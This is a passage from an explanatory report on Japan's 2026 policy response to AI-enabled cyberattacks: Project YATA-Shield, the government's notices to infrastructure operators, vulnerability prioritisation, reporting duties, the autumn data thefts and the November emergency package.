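Taira also said that some earlier models could find vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos, so Japan could act before it had access. Epoch AI's review partly supports him. It cites the start-up AISLE, which reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in code already picked out is easier than finding it in a whole program, but Taira's practical conclusion still seems right, because a carrier or broadcaster that waited for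 Mythos before checking its systems would have lost months.

Most operators would have limited use for the model, because they depend on software makers to fix flaws. They could gain more from early warning of those flaws, or from outside checks such as AI scans of town hall systems. In early November, amid a surge in cyberattacks, Japan was planning to seek early access to US AI companies' data on software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. If the government passed the data on quickly, operators would have time to plan repairs.

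### SoftBank and OpenAI offer to find and repair flaws

On 16 June 2026, two weeks after Japan received access to Mythos, SoftBank Group, its mobile carrier SoftBank Corp. and their joint venture with OpenAI announced "Patching as a Service". They would use OpenAI's technology to examine a customer's systems for vulnerabilities, plan the repairs and help make them. According to Japan.co.jp, the intended customers were about 3,000 major infrastructure companies, including airports, power companies and telecoms companies.

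SoftBank's offer deals with the slowest step in defence, which is repairing known flaws. A list of vulnerabilities is of little use to an operator with nobody free to fix them. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, spoke of using OpenAI's technology for defence as an obligation, but it is also a business. SoftBank Corp. is a carrier with its own network to protect, and it also sells protection to others, possibly including its competitors.

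Staffing is likely to be the bottleneck. About 50 people worked on the service at its launch, or one for every 60 target companies. SoftBank aimed to raise that to around 1,000. Each person would still have three companies to cover, and an old control system can keep an engineer busy for a long time.

Customers would also have to trust SoftBank and OpenAI with a detailed account of their weaknesses. Japan.co.jp asks where the companies would store that information, who could see it, and whether Japan would come to depend on one foreign supplier. Customers would need their own staff to approve changes, since a wrong repair could interrupt service. Large carriers have such staff, but regional operators have fewer, and Japan.co.jp lists regional operators' access to the service as unsettled.

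## What the operators were asked to do

Hayashi's request on 21 May 2026 was general. The detail was in two documents from 18 May: Project YATA-Shield, which contained the government's own plans, and the notice to operators.

### Project YATA-Shield and its nine measures

YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI". The name also alludes to the *Yata no Kagami*, the sacred mirror in Japan's imperial regalia. According to the health ministry's summary of the package, a mirror reflects things accurately, and officials wanted people to see AI-related threats as they are before responding.

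The package has nine measures in two branches:

| Finding and fixing vulnerabilities | Helping operators and government bodies |
|---|---|
| Closer cooperation with foreign governments and big technology companies | Notices and other communication to operators |
| A notice to software makers | Early work in finance, then in other sectors |
| Technical support from the Japan AI Safety Institute | Support for training |
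| Development of new technology | Measures for the government's own systems |
| Use of high-performance AI to strengthen Japan's response to cyberattacks | |

The notices were ready on the first day, so they could help a phone company or town hall much sooner than new technology, which can take years to develop. The government also promised to gather and analyse cyber defence information for operators, Jiji Press reported on 18 May. That would be most useful to small organisations, which have nobody to follow every new threat.

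On 31 July the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters made the package one of two top priorities in the year's cybersecurity plan, according to the lawyers Shimizu and Ishikawa. In November the government announced another package, worth $63 million, that includes faster incident response and a team that uses AI to test for vulnerabilities (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks*).

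### The notices to software makers and government bodies

The government urged operators, its own agencies and software makers to use advanced AI in their defences (Sakamaki, 2026, *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*). Each group received its own notice.

The government's notice to software makers asked them to find and remove vulnerabilities before releasing a product. For products already on sale, the government wanted them to keep track of vulnerabilities, write patches early and get them to customers quickly. The IPA, a public IT agency under the economy ministry, links the work before release to "secure by design", the principle that developers should build security in from the start (IPA, 2026).

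At least one large software maker was already working this way. On 12 May Microsoft announced a system in which more than 100 specialised AI agents look for flaws and check each other's findings. It had found 16 vulnerabilities in Windows networking code, including some that let an attacker run programs remotely on a victim's machine.

Software makers that follow the notice create more work for operators at first. Customers never have to deal with a flaw removed before release, but when a maker finds one in a product that carriers and town halls already use, they have another patch to install. The government's requests to operators make most sense as preparation for the additional patches that better searching will produce.

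The makers may also lose control of the timing. IPA describes Dirty Frag, a pair of vulnerabilities in the core of Linux that had existed for up to nine years. The researcher who found them was still following the usual coordinated disclosure process, which gives maintainers time to prepare a fix, when somebody else used AI to work out an exploit and published it. An operator that had no patch yet could protect itself by disabling the affected parts of Linux, if it knew which of its machines used them.

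The notice to government bodies resembles the one to operators but differs in how the work was to be checked. The NCO and the government bodies themselves were to audit what each body had done. For operators, the nine bodies planned only to check progress through the ministries in charge of each sector, and they asked operators to cooperate.

### Executives are to pay for security and follow it up

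In their 18 May notice, the nine bodies first asked operators' executives to treat cybersecurity as an investment that reduces later costs and losses, and as an expense essential to the business's future growth. They also asked the executives to decide how to handle the risks, assign a budget and staff, check whether the work was being done and deal with any problems.

The nine bodies directed the request at executives because a security team cannot do most of this alone. The team may know that an old server is dangerous, but someone above it has to pay for a new one or approve interrupting a service to replace it. For more detail, they referred operators to cybersecurity guidelines for management from the economy ministry and IPA.

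The case for security as an investment is stronger for some of Hayashi's operators than for others. A mobile carrier that prevents a long outage keeps customers and revenue. A town hall has no customers to lose, and a mayor who spends more on security has less for schools or roads. The nine bodies also said that a stoppage of essential services would obviously affect society, which is a better argument for a mayor. They offered no money in the notice and set no minimum budget or number of staff.

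### The basics, from asset lists to contractors

The nine bodies then asked operators to make sure that basic protections were in place. They referred to the unified standard, which was still a draft, and to the safety standards of each sector. The transport ministry's slides of 28 May give concrete examples of each item:

| Basic measure | What an operator would do |
|---|---|
| Asset management | Keep a list of systems and data, draw up network diagrams and watch for devices that nobody has approved |
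| Risk assessment | Work out what could go wrong, how much harm it would do and what to deal with first |
| Vulnerability management | Collect news of vulnerabilities, test systems regularly and install patches quickly |
| Access control | Give as few people as possible access, and require strong proof of identity |
| Monitoring | Study logs (records of activity on a system), respond to alerts and keep watch at all hours |
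| Backups | Copy data regularly, store the copies separately and practise restoring them |
| Continuity plans | Plan for cyberattacks as well as natural disasters, with substitutes for failed systems |
| Incident response | Decide in advance who does what, including who tells the executives and when to cut a connection |
| Contractors and suppliers | Check their security, and set requirements in contracts |

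The asset list comes first because, when a maker announces a vulnerability, the operator has to know whether it uses the product, on which machines and for which services. Without a list, staff spend the hours after the announcement, when the risk is greatest, searching for the product. A similar list of the components inside each program is useful because many commercial products contain freely available code that the buyer never chose.

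Contractors are the hardest item to control, because an operator can only write conditions into contracts and check that they are met. Industry groups can help pass requests down the supply chain. On 27 July the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association and its counterpart for parts makers sent carmakers' suppliers a letter worded much like the 18 May notice. The government's message took ten weeks to reach those suppliers by this route, though some had no doubt heard of Mythos elsewhere.

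### Advice from Britain and the United States

The nine bodies supported their requests with advice from two foreign governments. They took four fundamentals from the British AI Security Institute's report on Mythos Preview: regular security updates, strong access controls, careful configuration and comprehensive logs.

Each measure addresses a different part of an attack. Updates fix known security flaws, and access controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen password. Careful configuration includes switching off unneeded services. Logs do not stop an intruder, but without them the operator may never learn what the intruder did.

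The American advice was about two weeks old at the time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for protecting essential services in the United States, had launched its CI Fortify programme. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, CISA told operators to plan for a crisis in which they could not trust phone networks, the internet or their suppliers, and attackers were already inside the systems that control their equipment.

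CISA wanted operators to be able to isolate themselves and recover. An operator isolates itself by cutting its essential systems off from business networks and outside companies while keeping the service running. It prepares to recover by documenting its systems, backing up critical files and practising how to replace broken equipment or work by hand, as the American Hospital Association (2026) explained to its members. The nine Japanese bodies asked for plans and drills that would let operators restore damaged systems while still cut off.

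Isolation sounds simple but needs long preparation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published a detailed guide with international partners on 28 July, too late for the May requests but useful for judging them. It recommends isolating systems in stages as the threat grows, and gives the example of a fictional electricity transmission company:

1. Staff who work from home lose access to the systems that control equipment.
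2. Staff on the premises lose remote access too.
3. The company cuts all links between its office network and the control systems.
4. It cuts the less important links between control systems.
5. It isolates the control systems completely.

The company should decide in advance what would trigger each stage and keep a paper copy of the plan. It should also test isolating all vital systems at the same time, because a partial test may miss a hidden dependency.

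The American and British advice conflicts somewhat, because an isolated system cannot easily receive security patches. Staff who carry files to it on memory sticks may also bring in malicious software. The Australian guide acknowledges both risks. Isolating systems for a weekend does little harm, but after months of isolation an operator may reconnect machines with hundreds of known vulnerabilities.

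The advice also suits a power plant better than a phone company. A plant can disconnect from the internet and keep generating electricity, but an internet provider that disconnects from other networks can no longer provide its service. For organisations that depend on the internet, the Australian guide puts more weight on strengthening the boundary around essential systems, separating the tools that administrators use, and being able to rebuild quickly. It also advises operators in other sectors to treat any network they rent from a carrier as "untrusted and potentially hostile", and to encrypt what they send over it. Japanese carriers therefore had to secure their own networks while some of their largest customers prepared for those networks to fail or be used to attack them.

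### Zero trust, threat hunting and defensive AI

The nine bodies asked operators to carry out the basic measures, but only recommended that they consider the more advanced ones. That seems sensible, since a town without a reliable asset list has little use for the advanced measures yet.

Zero trust is a design in which systems check every attempt at access, whether from inside or outside the organisation. In older designs, a computer inside the office network can often reach many others freely, so an intruder who controls one can move on to the next. Under zero trust, the intruder has to get past a new check each time. An experiment described by IPA suggests why this could matter more in future. Researchers built a computer worm that runs an open AI model on its victims' machines and uses it to adapt the attack to each new target. The worm was a demonstration, but a network divided into separate,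 well-guarded sections would give it fewer places to spread. However, an operator may have to redesign old systems to adopt zero trust, which can take years.

Threat hunters assume that somebody has already broken in and search for traces that automatic alarms have missed, such as an administrator's account active at odd hours. According to Shimizu and Ishikawa, the government adopted a policy on 31 July to promote the practice, with training and analysis of attack methods for operators. Anthropic's data supports the emphasis on what happens after a break-in. The company studied 832 accounts misused between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that attackers were shifting from preparation, such as writing malicious software, towards activity inside a victim's network. The study covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, so it may not represent attackers in general.

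The nine bodies also encouraged operators to use high-performance AI to find vulnerabilities, detect attacks and respond to them. Operators did not need Mythos for this. At the end of April Anthropic had begun public testing of Claude Security, a tool that looks for flaws in a company's code. Sakamoto (2026) writes in *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる*, a Daiwa Institute of Research report, that the tool was good at finding vulnerabilities, while Anthropic had kept its ability to write attack code at about the level of earlier models.

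In a footnote, the nine bodies warned operators to manage the risk that their data could leak or that an AI company could train its models on it. A carrier that gives an AI tool its source code and network diagrams is sharing information an attacker would want, so it needs to know where that information goes and how long the supplier keeps it.

For training, the nine bodies suggested NICT's simulated-attack exercise (CYDER) and an IPA programme for people who will lead security work in industry. Both take time from staff who also install patches, so a small operator may have to choose between patching promptly and training its employees.

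### Preparing for many vulnerabilities at once

Most of what was new in the notice concerned the number of vulnerabilities and the speed of attacks. According to IPA's summary, the government was concerned about the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its misuse shrinking from months to hours.

Operators were asked to deal first with known vulnerabilities they had left unpatched. They were then to collect information on new ones, judge the risk of each, and quickly install a patch or reduce the risk in another way. If there were too many to handle at once, they were to rank them by potential harm, likelihood of exploitation and effect on the service. Because patching can interrupt a service, the nine bodies also recommended settling in advance who makes these decisions.

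Ranking vulnerabilities can get the most urgent ones fixed sooner. Suppose that a carrier learns of 400 vulnerabilities in one week, that 40 of them are in critical systems anyone can reach from the internet, and that its staff can fix 50 a week. If staff work in order of arrival, they need eight weeks to fix them all. If the 40 are spread evenly through the queue, staff fix only five of them each week, and the last five stay open until the eighth week. If staff rank the vulnerabilities first, they can fix all 40 in the first week, along with ten others.

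| | In order of arrival | Urgent ones first |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the 40 urgent repairs | 4.5 weeks | 1 week |
| Average wait for the other 360 | 4.5 weeks | 4.9 weeks |
| Time to finish all 400 | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |

Ranking therefore brings the urgent repairs forward by three and a half weeks on average and delays the others by less than three days. It does not reduce the total work. The other 360 vulnerabilities need interim protection for up to eight weeks, until staff reach them. If another 60 arrive every week after that, the backlog grows by ten a week, and the carrier may never repair the ones at the bottom of the list. It then has to find more staff, automate some of the work or retire some of its systems.

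The example also assumes that staff know which 40 are urgent, but somebody has to assess all 400 to find out. At 15 minutes each, that takes 100 hours, or two and a half weeks for one person, before repairs begin.

The government gave banks much more practical advice. The FSA's *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions in Response to Changes in Threat* (2026) came out on 22 May, the day after Hayashi's meeting. Since finance came first in the government's plans, the document is a good guide to what the government might later ask of carriers. The FSA gave institutions about a month, as a general guideline, and accepted that they could not greatly expand their IT staff in that time.

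The FSA told institutions to concentrate on their most important services, especially systems that outsiders can reach, such as internet banking. It asked them to close unnecessary connections, remove surplus administrator accounts and replace products that no longer receive patches. It also warned them against relying on the usual severity scores, because attackers increasingly use flaws with low scores, so an attacker could exploit one of the carrier's 360 less urgent vulnerabilities.

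The FSA suggested virtual patching as interim protection. The operator puts a filter in front of a vulnerable system to block traffic that looks like an attempt to use the flaw. The filter is often quicker to set up than a real patch and does not require changes to the system itself. But it protects only against traffic that passes through it, and attackers may change their code until it no longer matches the filter's rules. The FSA also recommended dividing networks into sections and improving intruder detection, in case the filter fails.

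The FSA also asked institutions to consider testing patches less before installing them, and told their executives to expect more system failures as a result. Banks normally test patches thoroughly, which can take longer than an attacker needs to exploit the flaw. The 18 May notice has no equivalent passage. Carriers and local governments face the same choice, and their security staff would have benefited from a document in which the government accepted some risk of outages in return for faster patching.

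Many operators also rely on contractors to install patches. The FSA told institutions to check that their contracts covered this work, including at night and on holidays, and that the contractors could cope if many customers needed help at once. Simultaneous requests could be a serious problem for local governments that share a contractor. If 30 towns call the same firm on the same evening, most will have to wait, even if each has ranked its vulnerabilities well.

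By July, Japanese security specialists were discussing an "era of mass patches". Kawaguchi (2026), an analyst at IPA, spoke on a panel with that title.

### How a report reaches the NCO and a warning comes back

The nine bodies asked operators to report incidents and signs of possible incidents to the NCO through their ministry, as usual. Under the action plan, the sector's CEPTOAR handles reports and warnings alongside the ministry. The NCO compares reports from different sectors and, if others are at risk, sends a warning back the same way.

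The nine bodies also asked operators to consult the police, who already meet many of them in local councils on cyberterrorism. The police can respond in person, for instance if an attack requires an on-site investigation.

This route lets the NCO spot patterns that no single operator can see. A phone company may regard a strange login as a minor fault, but if a railway and a hospital report the same thing in the same week, the NCO can recognise a campaign and warn everyone else. Because the ministry and the CEPTOAR know their sector, they can also put a general warning into terms its operators understand.

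The weakness is that one operator's report must go through four handovers before another operator is warned: to the ministry, to the NCO, back to a ministry and on to the operator. At each handover, somebody has to read the message, judge it and send it on. If each took two hours, a hypothetical figure, the warning would arrive after eight hours. In the British institute's December tests, the fastest run against a hardened network took less than five and a half hours.

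Even a fast relay could not have helped with some recent attacks, because they happened too quickly for a warning to pass from one company through two government offices to another. In May, attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for programmers, that was available for only 18 minutes. In that time it infected the computer of an employee at GitHub, which stores software code, and the attackers used stolen passwords to get into about 3,800 of GitHub's internal code collections, according to IPA.

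Delays can also occur before the first step. An operator has to notice the attack, and a small operator may have nobody watching on a weekend night. Its managers may then wait until they are sure of the facts, partly from fear of embarrassment. The nine bodies tried to counter this by asking for reports of signs of an attack as well as confirmed attacks, but they set no time limit. The transport ministry asked its sectors to report "promptly", which is open to interpretation.

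Attacks that use AI could also lead to more reports than officials can handle. The National Institute for Defense Studies, the defence ministry's research institute, has pointed out that skilled attacks used to require experienced people, which limited how many targets a group could attack. If software does more of that work, the same group can attack many operators at once. The NCO would then have to rank reports, as the carrier ranks vulnerabilities, and deal with some of them later.

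Concern about the speed of human responses grew during the year. Global Finance wrote that Japan's financial regulators had realised monitoring that depends on people could not keep up with AI attacks. The FSA's own request is more cautious, recommending better detection now and treating automated vulnerability management as a medium- to long-term goal. In August, News On Japan's *AI Transforms Cyber Conflict as Deterrence Becomes More Difficult* described fears that governments and companies would fail to stop automated attacks before they did serious damage. It quoted Taiyo Tsuchiya, a Keio University professor who had served on a government panel on active cyber defence, and who thought AI had fundamentally changed such attacks.

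The reporting route is therefore a poor way to stop an attack in progress. The operator has to do that itself, preferably with systems that can cut off an infected machine before anyone writes a report. The route is more useful over days and weeks, when attackers try the same method on one company after another. Operators can shorten the delay by also sharing information directly with each other. The FSA encouraged banks to do this through Financials ISAC Japan, a group where financial companies exchange security information.

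### Is the advice mostly old?

A carrier's head of security would have recognised nearly everything in the notice. Operators were making backups and installing patches long before Anthropic announced Mythos. Sakamoto published his report on the day of Hayashi's meeting, and wrote in its subtitle that companies needed to change their thinking and speed up, but that the essential measures were the same as before. He found no decisive remedy, and thought a company facing a publicly known flaw with no patch could only prepare as well as possible and endure.

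Sakamoto still thought the advice was worth following. He believed that attackers had the advantage and that thorough, unglamorous work done beforehand was probably the most effective defence available. Britain's AI Security Institute had reached a similar conclusion in April, when it urged organisations to get the basics right because Mythos Preview could take over weakly defended networks.

The institute's evidence for this was indirect. It had not compared similar networks with and without good access controls or up-to-date patches, so it could not say how much each measure would have helped. IPA's newsletter gives a more specific case. In June, a Linux flaw called Fragnesia, which an AI tool had discovered, let people with limited access to a computer give themselves full control. Tests showed that a system with several layers of protection could block the attack even with the flaw unpatched.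 IPA also noted that the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found belonged to familiar types, and concluded that the core of a good defence had not changed.

IPA reported a concern among specialists that monthly patching had become outdated, because people could now build an exploit within minutes. A town hall that patched on the first Monday of every month was following good advice in 2024, but by the summer of 2026 that routine could leave a known hole open for weeks after attackers had learned to use it. In *金融機関は AI 攻撃を AI で防げるのか*, a report for the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, Kashiwamura (2026) likewise argued that defenders should focus on responding faster, since nobody had shown that Mythos could defeat well-defended systems.

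Kashiwamura wrote that in June, and the British tests in December made it less reassuring. The autumn's attacks on old weaknesses showed that the basics are still necessary. But an operator can no longer assume they are enough against the best models. It also needs people or software that can respond during an attack.

The notice deserves more criticism for its lack of detail than for the age of its advice. The nine bodies sent the same list to national carriers and small towns, without saying how fast to patch, which measures to take first or what to do if they had no staff to carry them out. A carrier can work out those details itself, but a town with one IT employee needed to be told which few measures to take that month.

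## From requests to binding standards

The nine government bodies mentioned no penalty in their notice of 18 May 2026, and an operator that ignored it broke no rule. By the end of the year, the government had adopted a common standard, some companies had a legal duty to report attacks, and ministers were considering a tougher law. A wave of data thefts in the autumn had made the matter more urgent for them.

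### A standard that ministries have to pass on

The Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters adopted the unified standard on 31 July. Shimizu and Ishikawa describe three problems that led to it. Sectors and companies protected themselves to very different levels because they had no common benchmark. The action plan for critical infrastructure listed sectors without naming operators, so officials could not properly assess what each operator had done. Some companies and sectors under the Economic Security Promotion Act also fell outside the action plan.

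The standard is addressed mainly to government bodies. About once a year, the NCO and the ministries must draw up plans for each sector, and each ministry must identify the operators that its plan covers. Shimizu and Ishikawa expect ministries to do this by name. The ministries and industry bodies also write safety standards for their sectors, which have to include a common set of measures:

| Area | Examples of what a sector's rules must cover |
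|---|---|
| Governance | A security policy, budget and staff, audits, and checks on suppliers |
| Identifying risks | News of threats and vulnerabilities, risk assessments, vulnerability management |
| Protection | Access control, encryption, tested backups, logs, remote work and cloud services |
| Detection | Continuous monitoring and analysis of suspicious events |
| Response and recovery | Continuity plans that include cyberattacks, incident reports, crisis management |
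| New threats | Measures against faster and larger attacks that misuse AI |

Most of this was already in the May notice, but a ministry must now write the measures into its sector's rules and keep a list of the operators they apply to. With a list, it can ask each company what it has done and compare the answers from year to year. Operators are also to audit and monitor themselves.

The standard covers 16 sectors, after postal services joined the previous 15. The government will in principle include every sector and company covered by the Economic Security Promotion Act, which removes much of the mismatch between Japan's two lists of essential services.

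How far the safety standard binds an operator depends on the rules of its sector. Shimizu and Ishikawa mention no fine for falling short. A company has to take the standard seriously if its ministry can enforce it through the law governing the industry. If the standard is only an industry association's guideline, the company is in much the same position as in May, except that the ministry now has the company's name on a list.

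The standard also assumes that nobody can block every attack, so operators should keep the effects within tolerable limits. Each sector's rules will have to set those limits, because an hour without emergency calls could lead to deaths, while an hour without online parcel tracking is an inconvenience.

The two lawyers expected the standard to take effect in October 2026, after a public consultation.

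### Hidden intruders and 150 measures

The headquarters adopted its policy on threat hunting at the same meeting. Its secretariat had found that malware sometimes reached control systems deep inside a network and stayed hidden there for long periods, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Cybersecurity Policy for Early Threat Detection*. The policy covers government bodies and infrastructure operators, as well as other private companies whose data leaks could seriously harm Japan. As Shimizu and Ishikawa describe it, the policy offers support, but a company that wants to check its network for intruders still has to find people to do it.

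In August, the government published more detailed advice in draft guidelines with 150 measures. *Japan Shows Steps to Protect Infrastructure from Cyberattacks* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the government hoped ministries and industry groups would use the guidelines when writing safety standards. The draft mentions Claude Mythos as an example of the advanced models that attackers might use, and calls for defences to be improved quickly, including with sophisticated AI.

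In the draft, officials warned operators not to be overconfident about closed networks and unusual technical specifications. They also recommended insurance against ransomware (software that locks an organisation's data until it pays), but asked companies not to pay ransoms. Insurers could in effect enforce security standards by refusing to cover companies with poor security. The draft also calls for a move, as early as 2035, to encryption that quantum computers cannot easily break.

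A list of 150 measures addresses the complaint that the May notice lacked detail, but makes another complaint worse. A town whose only IT employee completed one measure a week would need almost three years to finish the list. A ministry or association could help by marking the ten most urgent measures in its own rules.

The government accepted comments until 26 August and planned to publish the final guidelines by the end of September. It is unclear whether the government met that date.

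### The duty to report attacks

The main part of the law on cyber response capability came into force on 1 October 2026. Under Article 5, a designated infrastructure company that learns of an attack on its important computers must report it to the minister in charge of its sector and to the prime minister. Under a joint order by the ministries concerned, the company first reports what it knows "promptly" and then submits a further report within 30 days of learning of the attack, according to 日本時事新聞's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026).

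Reporting in two stages makes sense because a company rarely understands an attack on its first day, when the staff who could explain it are busy trying to stop it. But the order does not define "promptly" in hours, so one company may send a short message the same afternoon while another waits three days for its lawyers. Officials would also find it hard to penalise a late report without a fixed deadline.

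On 6 November, Prime Minister Takaichi asked ministers to aim for news of an attack to reach the government within a few hours if possible, and at least on the same day, according to the prime minister's office. She did not say whether the ministries would set a specific time limit in their order. 日本時事新聞 argued that they should, since the first report need contain only what the company already knows. That seems right, because a short message takes a carrier very little effort and may help another carrier block the same attack.

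The duty has other limits. It does not apply to town halls as such, or to small carriers that the government has not designated. Under Article 42, the government can give software makers information about vulnerabilities and ask them for documents, but they only have to make an effort to cooperate. A company can also report every attack on time and still leave its servers unpatched.

The chapters that let the government collect and use communications data are due to take effect on 22 November 2027. The law provides for a review about three years after that. But in November 2026, five weeks after the law's reporting duty took effect, Takaichi told ministers to consider amending the law.

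### The data thefts of autumn 2026

By early November unauthorised access had affected dozens of Japanese companies and government agencies, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). Three organisations gave details on a single day, 23 October, as reported in Japan Today's *Japan to launch team of white-hat hackers to counter waves of cyberattacks*:

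| Organisation | What it disclosed |
|---|---|
| Sagawa Express, a parcel company | Names, addresses and phone numbers from up to 53.23 million shipments may have leaked |
| Park24, a parking and car-sharing company | The attack affected 1.46 million images of identity documents, such as driving licences |
| Arcadia, which sends disaster information for local governments | Up to 3.13 million email addresses may have leaked, and about 1.42 million suspicious emails went out from its system |

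These cases show how much the rules for critical infrastructure leave out. Neither official list has a sector for parking or car sharing. Arcadia is a contractor, so a standard for local governments applies to it only if they put security conditions in its contract and check that it meets them. Yet people may ignore a genuine flood warning after receiving a fraudulent email from the same sender.

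Eight public and specialist bodies issued warnings between 7 and 9 October, according to the NCO's list. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications sent its own on 9 October. It sent a second on 13 October, after NICT, the research institute it had invited to the May meeting, identified one cause of the thefts.

NICT found that attackers were studying publicly available Android apps to look for weaknesses in the servers that the apps exchange data with. Those servers often hold customers' records. The app itself could be free of flaws, so a company might have believed the company was safe after checking only its app.

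In its second warning, the ministry told companies not to trust a message just because it appeared to come from their app. The server itself has to check who is making the request and what that person is allowed to see. The same problem could affect iPhone apps and websites. NICT advised companies to look for signs that someone had already broken in, check their servers for vulnerabilities and restrict unnecessary access until they had fixed any they found.

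Another emergency came late on 21 October, when a patch appeared for a serious vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Some ministries and companies took web pages or services offline as a precaution. The industry ministry spread the warning through about 1,000 industry organisations. By 23 October, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had notified local governments and infrastructure operators in telecoms, broadcasting and the post. Five months after the meeting with Hayashi, the government was still relying on requests sent through ministries and associations, though it sent them quickly.

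### What investigators know about the attackers' use of AI

The clearest evidence of AI use comes from JPCERT/CC, a Japanese organisation that coordinates responses to computer security incidents. Its staff examined servers that attackers may have used in the thefts, and confirmed in *連続不正アクセス事案の攻撃手法に関する調査* (JPCERT/CC, 2026) that attackers had used AI to scan for known vulnerabilities and to attack through the connections between apps and servers. The attackers had also targeted online services for people outside Japan.

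On 23 October JPCERT/CC updated its warning to include attempted attacks with AI tools meant for security testing, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *JPCERT/CC、AI侵入試験ツールを悪用した攻撃を追加 相次ぐ不正アクセスの注意喚起*. 日本時事新聞 reported that the NCO issued a warning with 23 examples of countermeasures on 5 November, and that the ministry passed it on to its operators the next day. In that warning, the NCO considered it very likely that attackers were using AI to study and break into their targets. NICT's analysts were more cautious and wrote that AI could make such attacks more efficient and spread them to more systems.

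There is no public evidence that the thieves used Claude Mythos. JPCERT/CC's findings concern the wave of attacks as a whole, so they do not show that the thieves used AI to steal from Sagawa Express, Park24 or any other company.

When the government adopted its emergency package in November, it acknowledged that basic security had been inadequate in many of the recent cases, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Emergency Cybersecurity Package amid Data Breaches* (2026). In *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身* (2026), the technology blogger Jxck also pointed to design mistakes and outdated software, and took the view that not all of the publicly known attacks required AI.

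The thefts are therefore better evidence of neglected basic security than of what Mythos can do. They fit the concern behind the May meeting in one respect, since attackers who automate the search for known flaws can try many more companies. The thefts do not show that Hayashi's request failed, because many victims were outside the sectors he addressed and some may never have read the notice.

### The ruling party asks for stronger powers

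Taira and his colleagues at the LDP's cybersecurity headquarters took new proposals to Takaichi on 23 October. They had finished the text three days earlier, after hearing from worried voters in their constituencies. They said Japan was on the eve of a cyber emergency and warned of "saturation attacks", in which AI attacks so many systems at once that defenders cannot keep up. The proposals were addressed to 11 ministries and agencies, and 春夏冬 describes them in detail.

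The party wanted a new cyber response headquarters led by the prime minister's office, with the NCO as its secretariat. In a serious attack, the headquarters would meet quickly and direct all ministries. This would shorten the usual process, in which each ministry deals with its own sectors, and would also help with companies that belong to no protected sector.

Several proposals would put more pressure on companies:

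- The Personal Information Protection Commission, which supervises how companies handle personal data, should not hesitate to inspect them or issue orders if they report a large leak late or play it down.
- Listed companies should disclose important information about their cybersecurity in their annual securities reports.
- Businesses should follow basic rules, set industry by industry, on how long they may keep images of identity documents.

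The commission's powers are especially useful because they apply whether or not a company is on a list of essential services. Disclosure instead gives investors a reason to ask questions, but a company that describes its defences too precisely also informs attackers.

The party also asked the government to consider making the My Number identity card compulsory, so that more services could check identities securely. It wanted the government to be ready to consider using data about domestic communications if the foreign-related data allowed by the 2025 law proved insufficient. In 2024 the police traced 99.4% of the attack-related traffic they observed to foreign addresses, according to an NCO explanation of the law, but attackers can also misuse ordinary people's devices inside Japan.

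Five of the proposals concerned the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications: telecoms companies' security, NICT's research, the misuse of people's devices in attacks, local governments, and quantum encryption. The minister, Fujii, called all five extremely important. In response, he cited two expert panels already working on telecoms, fiscal 2027 budget requests, and support for local governments.

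### The emergency package of 6 November

Takaichi held the first meeting of a new group of cybersecurity ministers on 26 October and asked for an emergency package by about the end of the following week. The ministers approved it on 6 November, at a meeting scheduled for half an hour, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's agenda. Officials had 11 days to write it, nearly twice as long as they had for Project YATA-Shield.

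The package has four parts: basic security with the help of AI, better collection of information and investigation, a more strategic response to attacks, and help for victims. It contains several new teams, which are easy to confuse:

| Team | Task | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| "Top gun" team at IPA | Test systems by simulating attacks, train security companies and develop tools | By the end of November 2026 |
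| Outreach team at the NCO | Contact organisations at risk and advise them before an attack succeeds | Launched on 27 November |
| Public-private cyber rescue squad | Support victims' first response | Secretariat by the end of March 2027 |
| Joint response team | Send officials, police and Self-Defence Forces staff to the most serious cases | No date reported |
| Police forensic team | Preserve logs and other evidence soon after an attack | No date reported |

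Jiji Press' *Japan's Emergency Package to Feature Cyber Rescue Squad* (2026) gives the rescue squad's deadline and the joint team's membership. For most of the rest, Jxck's blog quotes or summarises the official text. Jxck welcomed the attempt to divide the work between the teams but found it hard to tell what they would do.

The outreach team is of most interest to the operators Hayashi met because it does not wait for a company to ask for help. The NCO analyses current attacks, chooses organisations that may be in danger and contacts them. It then checks for suspicious emails and websites and looks at how the organisations handle vulnerabilities. 日本時事新聞 reported that the team would have only a few dozen people. A team that size can reach only a small share of Japan's infrastructure companies and municipalities, so its usefulness depends heavily on how well the NCO chooses.

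The government also wanted companies to delete personal data they no longer need, so that there is less to steal. The Personal Information Protection Commission aims to revise its security guidelines in January 2027. Ministers would also speed up discussions on forcibly blocking access to websites that display stolen data, a question that involves telecoms companies and the secrecy of communications.

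Reports that the package was worth 10 billion yen, or $63 million, refer only to what the cabinet took from its reserve fund for immediate needs:

| Recipient | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Police Agency | 4.1 billion yen | Equipment for cybersecurity work |
| Digital Agency | 3.8 billion yen | Security of its own systems |
| Cabinet Secretariat | 2.0 billion yen | AI checks of important government systems |

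All of the money went to the central government. Carriers and local governments might benefit indirectly from better police work, but they received nothing for their own servers. Takaichi asked ministers to keep working on funding for the whole package but did not give a total.

She also asked Toshiharu Furukawa, who now had Matsumoto's cybersecurity brief, to consider amending the law on cyber response capability to improve the collection of information on attacks against Japan. He was to study how the NCO could detect and analyse suspicious traffic to private companies as well as government bodies. Takaichi set no deadline for a bill. Apart from that possible amendment and the commission's guidelines, the package mostly supports companies and places few new demands on them.

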